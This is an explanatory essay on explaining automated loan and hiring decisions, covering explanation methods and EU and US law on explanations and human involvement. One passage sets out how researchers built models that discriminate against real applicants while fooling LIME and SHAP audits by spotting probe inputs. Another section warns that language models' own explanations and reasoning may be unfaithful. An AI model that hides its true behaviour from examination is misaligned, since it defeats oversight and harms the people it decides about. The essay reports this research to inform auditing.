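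Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates the effect of small changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with the average. If her income is far below average but the model's curve is flat at that point, income could get a large SHAP value and a LIME coefficient near zero, and both would be correct. A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME has several sources of uncertainty. For instance, it fits its formula to a sample of altered files, and another sample can give another formula.

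*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but it also makes agreement weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since the agreement may result from the training.

The freedom to choose among explanations is more worrying when the person giving one has something to hide. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a complex model's output has no single correct explanation. A lender can therefore try several methods and settings and, without falsifying anything, send out whichever explanation is hardest to dispute.

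A dishonest lender could go further. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminate openly against real people and look innocent under examination. They exploited the fact that the altered files often don't resemble real ones. Random changes produce combinations that hardly occur in life, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and a second program can learn to recognise them. The finished model then follows a simple rule:

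e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real file, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the discriminatory model and ψ a harmless one. Real applicants get f. LIME and SHAP mostly see ψ.

The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the loan applicants, f decided purely by gender, and ψ used the size of the repayments relative to income. For the defendants and communities, f decided purely by race. The researchers reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important.

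The attack can't hide discrimination from a regulator who compares the actual approval rates of men and women, because the rigged model still discriminates against real applicants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made a similar comparison with the childcare benefits data. Slack and colleagues' result is still a strong reason not to accept a lender's SHAP charts as proof that it doesn't discriminate.

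Later research has raised more doubts about technical explanations. According to Günther and colleagues, researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless, and that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. Work published in 2026 added evidence that explanations can be manipulated and that the methods themselves are unstable.

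### Why a strange explanation doesn't overturn a refusal

Even an accurate explanation that nobody has manipulated may reveal something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German loan data and looked for counterfactuals for the applicants it rejected. One person had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved by asking for 1,382. LIME also indicated that, for applications similar to this one, a larger request raised the chance of approval.

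Freiesleben and colleagues show that this doesn't prove the refusal was a mistake, although most people would think it does. That holds even if the applicant is right that borrowing more should never help. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which is also their real probability of repayment. The lender wants to approve everyone with x above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x for anyone below 0.5.

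An applicant at x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused a loan. A counterfactual search finds that at x = 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, which is enough for approval. The applicant can fairly object that two such similar people should get the same answer. However, the model's error is the approval at x = 0.26, where the real probability is only 0.26. Correcting the model would mean that applicants at both values are refused.

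Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three kinds of complaint, if the applicant's objection is sound and the explanation is accurate enough, the model must be wrong for some cases similar to the applicant's. The applicant may object that someone very similar got a different decision, which a counterfactual can show; that a feature counts in the wrong direction, which LIME can show; or that the rule behind the refusal, which an anchor can show, conflicts with a good reason to approve. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so such an error is a reason to examine the decision more closely, not to reverse it.

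Evidence for reversing a decision has to concern the applicant's own case. The three accepted grounds (wrong data, overlooked evidence and conflicting models) all meet that condition, but each requires something different from the bank.

Wrong data is the simplest case. Brandt needs to see the entries in her file, prove which one is false and have someone run the corrected file through the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs themselves. Brandt needs none of the four explanation methods for this, and a plain list of the recorded facts would help her more than any of them.

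Overlooked evidence is harder to handle, because the model can't calculate how Brandt's new employment contract changes her chance of repaying. She has to persuade a person that it raises that chance above 0.90. The argument for listening to her is the old philosophical principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that giving an ideal predictor more facts doesn't increase its wrong decisions on average, but the proof works only for a threshold of 0.5.

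At the bank's threshold of 0.90, considering more facts can lead to more mistakes. Suppose 100 applicants each seem to have a 94 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 6. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and 50 have an 88 per cent chance. The bank now refuses the second 50, 44 of whom would have repaid. It is still better off by its own weighting, because a threshold of 0.90 treats a bad loan as nine times as costly as a lost good customer, and losing 44 good customers is less costly than making 6 bad loans (6 × 9 = 54). The principle therefore still gives the bank a reason to consider the contract, but it doesn't guarantee that considering more evidence will lead to fewer wrongful refusals.

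The third ground, disagreement among equally good models, also needs care. In Brandt's case, three models would approve her and seven would refuse her, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. That figure applies only before anyone knows which model the bank got. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if her features warrant approval, and the seven-to-three split doesn't give the probability of that. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the split to each applicant, using models sampled without regard to that person's file. They concede that training and vetting many models would be a burden. Letting applicants query the model could also expose trade secrets.

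### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, at least for complaints of discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers screened out after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has the start of a discrimination case. He would still have to show that his illness caused the result and had no bearing on the job. For a feature that an employer is not allowed to use at all, the counterfactual can be enough: "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview."

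The apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues arises because the two papers address different questions. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the decision misjudged the applicant, and deliberately leave discrimination aside. A refusal based on race is objectionable even if the applicant would have defaulted. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to trigger a review.

Their other two cases fit the pessimistic view better. In the first, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk wouldn't be high if he ate meat. The pattern behind the prediction is real, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a good argument only if he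 already knows all this. In the second case, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake if it happened to mention that ratio, but there is no reason why it should. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to ask applicants to check their records.

Even for discrimination, a person needs the right counterfactual. A model might reject a black woman who would also have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but would have succeeded as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of features as well as single ones. Two features require three tests and ten require 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. A model may also have no field for race but rely on postcodes that are closely linked to it. A tester then can't change race in the file, and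 changing the postcode gives weaker evidence of discrimination.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants question the model themselves, several times, with help from a case worker who knows the field. This stops the organisation from picking a convenient counterfactual. But someone who could ask unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so questions must be limited, and applicants may run out before they find the fault. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some outside support for the interactive approach. It describes a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that interactive ones helped users most and were the least common.

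### Models simple enough to read

A lender could avoid the difficulty of explaining a complex model by using a simple one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and that decisions with serious consequences call for models people can read directly. With a small decision tree, the bank could show Brandt the exact path to her refusal ("unpaid court judgment: yes; income below €3,000: yes; refuse"), and she would see the false entry at once.

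Afroogh and colleagues put the logic behind Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations as a dilemma. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong in places, and the recipient usually can't tell where. This slightly overstates the problem, because a statement can be incomplete and still be true. "Without the judgment we would have approved you" leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model, but anyone can verify it by running the file again without the judgment. Rudin's objection is therefore stronger against LIME and SHAP, which summarise a model's behaviour, than against a single tested counterfactual.

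Günther and colleagues' results give her some support on different grounds, because they imply that post-hoc methods are most trustworthy for models that are already fairly simple. SHAP becomes informative once a tree has a known limit on its depth, but it is hardly necessary for a tree with three levels and eight endpoints. It might still be useful for summarising a tree with ten levels, which can have 1,024 endpoints.

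The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee assumed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that almost no readable rule-based system was suitable for text or images. A loan application is a much easier case because its features, such as income and debt, already mean something to a person. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and complains that most practitioners don't try to build a readable alternative. This argument concerns where the burden of proof should lie and doesn't measure accuracy.

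On the German loan data, Freiesleben and colleagues' tree with at most three levels classified about 73 per cent of the test cases correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for a tree with 16 levels. The deeper tree also wrongly rejected 26.4 per cent of the good applicants, compared with 7.1 per cent for the shallow one. So extra complexity can make a model both harder to read and less accurate. This comparison is limited evidence, though, because the researchers let the deep tree grow without limit as an example of a model that memorises its training data, and a well-built complex model might have been more accurate than both. Since 70 per cent of the applicants in the data were good, approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, which is more accurate than the deep tree and nearly as accurate as the shallow one.

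A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it trains the best readable model and the best complex one on its own past loans and compares them. A general estimate of that loss would not be enough for a particular bank to choose between them. Freiesleben and colleagues note that if the two models perform equally well, a developer may choose the more readable one. If the complex model is one percentage point more accurate, it makes 100 more correct decisions for every 10,000 applicants. The bank would have to weigh these against the errors that staff and applicants would catch if they could read the model. An employer that sorts free-text application letters may find a much larger difference in accuracy.

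### When a language model gives its own reasons

Because a language model generates text, it can produce reasons as easily as decisions. An employer that uses one to sift applications could ask the model why Brandt was rejected and get a fluent paragraph about her lack of management experience. Afroogh and colleagues call this a self-explanation. It takes less computation than SHAP and is far easier to read.

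LIME and SHAP, despite their faults, measure how a model's output responds to changes in its input. A model's explanation of its own decision is a different kind of evidence because it is only more output. It may be a paragraph that commonly accompanies rejections, regardless of what led to this one. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation represents what the model actually computed, and a self-explanation can be sensible, polite and consistent with the file without being faithful. The same caution applies to step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because the order of the text doesn't prove that the answer depended on the reasoning.

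The employer can test the model's explanation as the other methods do, by changing the input and seeing whether the result changes. It can add five years of management experience to Brandt's application and run it again. If the model still rejects her, lack of experience was at most part of the reason. The employer can then restore the original application and change only her name. If she now gets an interview, her name affected the result and the explanation left that out. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the employer should compare rejection rates over many runs. Passing these tests makes the explanation more credible but doesn't show that it is complete, because nobody can try every change.

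Researchers can also study a model's internal components, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Afroogh and colleagues regard it as legitimate technical analysis. But the resulting description is written for specialists and may be complex, and it would not give Brandt a statement she could dispute.

A system's explanation of its own decision may happen to help a rejected job applicant even if it doesn't give the real reason. If the explanation mentions an unpaid court judgment that isn't hers, she can point out the error, and the employer would then have to correct the file and decide again. If it mentions only her lack of experience, the employer has no good grounds for recording that as the reason until someone has tested whether it was.

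## What must be explained by law, and to whom?

A bank may know exactly why its software refused Ilse Brandt and still prefer not to tell her. In the European Union, her oldest legal basis for demanding an answer is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it entitled her to an explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR

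Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects and usually lets people contest those it allows, but it doesn't mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't themselves create binding duties.

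Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, because lawmakers had left the right out of the binding text. On their reading, people could learn only how a system works in general. The bank would need only tell Brandt that it scores applicants on income, account history and public records. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* similarly reads recital 71 more as a recommendation to developers than as a duty.

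Selbst and Powles answered, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description of the bank's criteria would fail that test, because Brandt couldn't tell from it that there was anything to contest.

### The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that found her not creditworthy.

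When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. It refused to say more, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency still provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

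The Vienna court now had to decide what information the agency owed her. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also hand over a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

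The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people can't effectively use their rights to express a view on a decision and contest it if they can't understand the reasons for it, so the information has to help them exercise those rights.

The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of her data the software used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them. The organisation must meet this duty even if the system is complicated. It can't do so by sending a formula or describing every step, because most people couldn't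 follow either, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself.

The word "actually" mattered in CK's case because the favourable score she received didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. The CJEU held that the agency must explain how it reached the assessment that the phone company used, and any difference between that assessment and what it had told CK.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This helps lenders, but it leaves them some room to choose a convenient counterfactual. The bank's sentence about €300 more income a month should not satisfy the judgment by itself, because Brandt would still not know that the bank had used a court record.

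Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not their effect in the individual case. That approach is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result. If Brandt learns that court judgments count for 10 per cent of the bank's scores on average, she still doesn't know whether one counted against her.

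The most useful part of the judgment for Brandt may be the CJEU's point that checking whether personal data are accurate falls under the general right of access in Article 15(1), not under point (h). She can ask the bank for a copy of the data it holds about her, find the stranger's debt and have it corrected, whether or not the decision was solely automated. The right to an explanation under point (h) clearly covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so the bank might dispute it if a credit officer had genuinely weighed her application. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the CJEU extended Article 22 to a credit agency's score when the lender draws strongly on it.

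### When the bank claims a trade secret

The bank may object that explaining its scores would reveal a trade secret. Under the CJEU's ruling, it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much Brandt may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a national parliament can't decide the outcome of that balancing in advance.

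The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. This could matter to Brandt because the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank could tell Brandt that it had counted a court judgment against her without disclosing the other woman's address.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, calls disclosure to an authority a first step, since consumers still can't demand the contested information directly. The procedure may also be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer, and the case then had to return to Vienna. If a lender expects most applicants to give up long before then, it has some incentive to claim a trade secret even when its claim is weak.

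### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, Brandt has had an easier claim under Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which EU countries implement through national law. Article 18(8) applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Górski notes that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's. The bank can't avoid the duty by having an officer confirm the refusal, even if the officer really considers it.

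Brandt can request human intervention from the bank, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the decision. Because the explanation and the review are part of one procedure, it should be harder for the bank to send her a standard letter and close the file. The directive doesn't guarantee that the review will lead to a loan.

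It also gives her a legal standard to cite. Article 18(3) requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. Another woman's debt is not accurate information about Brandt, so she can argue that the bank's assessment was unlawful as well as wrong.

The directive leaves open how much the bank must tell Brandt about the "logic" of its processing. Górski observes that this could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. He regards the GDPR as an important guide because its wording is so similar. If courts agree, they will probably apply the *Dun & Bradstreet* test to consumer credit, and both extremes would fail it. A bare mention of AI wouldn't show Brandt which of her data counted, and she couldn't be expected to understand the formulas.

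### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains its own right to explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

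This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers decision support. If an employer's recruiter rejects Brandt after reading a score, the employer still has a duty to explain the decision. The "main elements of the decision" should include how the recruiter interpreted the score, so explaining the software alone would not be enough.

In other respects Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR. It applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, which probably excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably not have covered the income averaging behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, whereas the GDPR applies to automated decisions made by any kind of software. Article 86 also gives no right to have the decision reviewed. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* argues that the wording doesn't adequately address AI's role in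 individual decisions, and proposes reading Article 86 together with the rights to good administration and an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That would help more with decisions by public authorities than with a refusal by a private bank.

Brandt probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems. But that chapter determines which systems are high-risk, and lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

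Whether Article 86 will cover credit scoring is also uncertain. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessments, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses credit scoring as its example of a system subject to the Act's explanation duties. But under Article 86(3), the right to explanation applies only "to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski argues that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to borrowers, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives them such a right.

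Górski is probably right about most of what Brandt would want to know, but "to the extent" suggests that the two rights should be compared, not that a whole industry is exempt. Where the directive gives a borrower less than Article 86 does, the borrower could still rely on Article 86 for the rest. Some uses of credit scores also fall outside the directive. CK, for example, wanted a phone contract, and an ordinary contract for a continuing service isn't normally consumer credit.

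Górski's reasoning also applies beyond lending. Article 86 may add little for solely automated decisions, because after *Dun & Bradstreet* the GDPR also provides a right to explanation. Article 86 would matter mainly where a person decides with the help of a score and no other EU law requires reasons, as in much of recruitment. Metikoš and Ausloos (2024), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, argue that disputes over the GDPR's right to explanation raise similar questions of interpretation for the AI Act. Courts may therefore spend some years on points the CJEU has already decided for the GDPR.

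### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require them to explain an "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. A lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

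Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. If Brandt had applied to an American bank, a refusal citing only "our lending criteria" would have been unlawful unless the bank also told her how to obtain the reasons. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, companies generally list at most four reasons.

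The lender's notice might list "unpaid court judgment" as a reason, which would be enough for Brandt to suspect a mistake. But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It doesn't have to tell Brandt how much more she would need to earn, or that removing the judgment would have changed the result. The American duty therefore helps applicants find wrong data more than it helps them see how the decision could have gone the other way.

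The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, the bureau stated that lenders can't use a model so complex that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In the second, from September 2023, it stated that lenders can't pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form if the real reason isn't listed. If a decision was based on where a customer shops, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

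The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so lenders can no longer rely on them for its current position. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific reasons and contain no exception for complicated models. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changing Regulation B's rules on discrimination claims and special lending programmes, but not the duty to give reasons. A bank that told an American Brandt "the model is too complex to explain" would run much the same legal risk as before, though the bureau might be less likely to pursue it.

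### What staff and regulators must receive

The letter to an applicant is only one of the explanations the law requires. Sovrano and colleagues describe two duties in the AI Act besides Article 86. The provider must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. It must also give the deployer instructions on the system's limits, the interpretation of its output and human oversight. Both duties are in the postponed chapter on high-risk systems.

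| Recipient | What the law provides for | What it means for Brandt's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The logic applied to her data and the reasons for the result (GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive); her recorded data (GDPR) | She learns that the bank counted a court judgment against her |
| Deployer | Instructions for use from the provider (AI Act) | The credit officer learns that the model ignores employment contracts |
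| Regulator | Technical documentation (AI Act); any information needed for an investigation (GDPR) | Investigators can test whether the name search confuses other applicants |

These duties can fail separately. If the software company's manual leaves out the fact that the model has no field for an employment contract, the officer can't tell Brandt that the bank overlooked hers. She might get a clear letter that omits the best argument for a review. Conversely, a regulator could receive thousands of pages on the model while applicants still got a one-line refusal.

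Regulators can also see information that no applicant is entitled to see. Górski notes that the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce its rules on products, access to source code in some cases. A data protection authority can use its GDPR powers to obtain whatever information it needs for its tasks. An investigator might need the source code to find out why the search matched the wrong person, though Brandt can dispute a false entry without it.

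### Do the technical methods satisfy the law?

Most explanation methods were not designed with these duties in mind. Most research on explainable AI concentrates on technical metrics instead of regulatory compliance (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025). *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several fields of law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company managers. The required properties differed between fields, and existing methods didn't fully meet any field's requirements. They fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how far a user could trust the explanation. Three of the same researchers have since conducted a systematic review of the gap between the law and explanation methods.

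Lawyers have trouble with these explanations too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations to legal experts and practitioners to learn what they expected under the GDPR, and found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. If specialists in the regulation struggle with them, Brandt is unlikely to understand the same chart any better.

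Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well ten explanation methods fit the AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as how faithfully its explanations reflect the model, how stable they are and how few features they mention, then decided which properties each article of the Act requires. In their view, Article 86 requires a faithful, stable and short explanation of one decision, while technical documentation requires a detailed account of the whole system. A document that suits a regulator will therefore usually be wrong for an applicant.

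Each method's score is the average of its scores in three categories. SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, so its score for Article 86 is 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. Anchors come second with 0.68. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, scores 0.67, and LIME scores 0.40.

This ranking is a poor guide to what a bank should send Brandt. The ratings are expert judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation is hard to reconcile with the rigged models that Slack and colleagues hid from it. The order stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 20 per cent, but this didn't test the ratings the order depends on. They also warn that the scores don't prove compliance.

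The ranking also leaves out contestation, the purpose that the CJEU put first. A negative SHAP value for "court judgment" might prompt Brandt to ask about the judgment, but a well-chosen counterfactual would show her whether she would have got the loan without it. The ranking marks DiCE down because it may produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. That is a fault in an automated report, but a smaller one if an officer chooses a relevant counterfactual, tests it and sends Brandt the result.

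### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks better methods would not solve the problem, because technical explanations are suited to developers' questions. A bank might tell a 55-year-old applicant that age contributed 40 per cent to the refusal. This describes how the software reached its output, but not why the bank was entitled to refuse. He compares the bank to a judge, who has to set out the facts, the rules and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert has decided, and a bank that buys a credit score should have a similar obligation. Without it, Górski argues, the right to explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance that does nothing for consumers.

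*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that explanation rights offer a reassuring but misleading answer to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a model with thousands of interacting features, but less so for Brandt's complaint, because she can dispute a false entry without understanding how the model works.

Górski's proposal would improve most refusal letters, especially where a feature lowers the score but isn't an acceptable reason for refusal. An employee who had to justify using the applicant's age might notice that there was no good justification. But a sound justification can still have nothing to do with the decision. The bank could write that Brandt's income is low for a €12,000 loan, cite its lending policy and never mention the court judgment that made the difference. Górski suggests that language models could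 eventually draft justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Language models could also make convincing but irrelevant letters very easy to produce.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* test helps prevent this, since the bank must explain the procedure and principles it *actually* applied. A good letter to Brandt would therefore include both kinds of statement: "We recorded an unpaid court judgment against you. Without it, your score would have been 0.93 and we would have approved the loan. We count unpaid judgments because they suggest that a borrower may struggle to repay." The last sentence gives a reason that she, a regulator or a court can assess. If the bank sent only that sentence, Brandt would learn its policy on court judgments but not that it had applied the policy to her.

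## When does the law require a human, and what involvement counts?

Ilse Brandt gets an explanation only after the bank's software has refused her. Other rules apply earlier, and either limit when an organisation may leave a decision to software or require people to oversee the system. Organisations often respond by adding an employee to the process, and regulators then have to work out whether that employee decides anything.

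### The prohibition in the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. Brandt didn't need to opt out before she applied.

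Article 22(2) allows three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(4) adds stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Brandt's bank would probably rely on the contract exception. It would have to argue that automation is necessary, which would be difficult because it employs credit officers who could decide her case. An online lender that receives 50,000 applications a month and promises an answer within a minute would have a better argument. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision still apply under the contract and consent exceptions.

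The bank therefore has two lawful options. It can give a person a real part in the decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate the decision under one of the exceptions and provide human intervention afterwards to those who ask for it.

### When the score is the decision

In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that calculates credit scores. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors it used and their weights. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

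The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges found all three conditions of Article 22(1) met. The word "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

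The judges were worried about a gap in the law that would let two companies split an automated decision and leave the applicant without an explanation from either. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

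Having an employee at the lender sign the refusal doesn't solve SCHUFA's problem, because the score itself is the decision and nobody took part in calculating it. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, because the case involved three parties and the argument about missing information is weaker when the bank has the model. But if a credit officer at Brandt's bank refuses nearly everyone the software scores below 0.90, the score plays the same role as it did for OQ.

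The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. "Almost all cases" is enough, but a court might find it harder to decide about a bank that refuses 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants. A high figure could also be misleading, because an officer might examine each file carefully and still usually agree with the software, so a court would need to know what the officer looked at.

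SCHUFA could still try to show that an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition. Through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, 171 French drivers filed the complaint with the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary, places the incidents between 2018 and 2022.

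Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as a needless detour that raised the fare, and temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged. It also blocked drivers whose customer ratings were too low. The Dutch authority found that this block became permanent if the ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They affected drivers significantly because drivers couldn't earn anything on the platform while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices.

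Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling for Reuters, reports the company's defence. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, it never automated a permanent deactivation, and its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

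The appeal may resolve the factual dispute over permanent deactivation. Even if Uber wins that dispute, the temporary suspensions remain at issue. A driver who loses a week's income has a good case that the effect is significant, and a review that starts after the suspension doesn't involve a person in the original decision. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

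The maximum fine under the GDPR is 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion and the €825 million fine was a little under half of that. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine. Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

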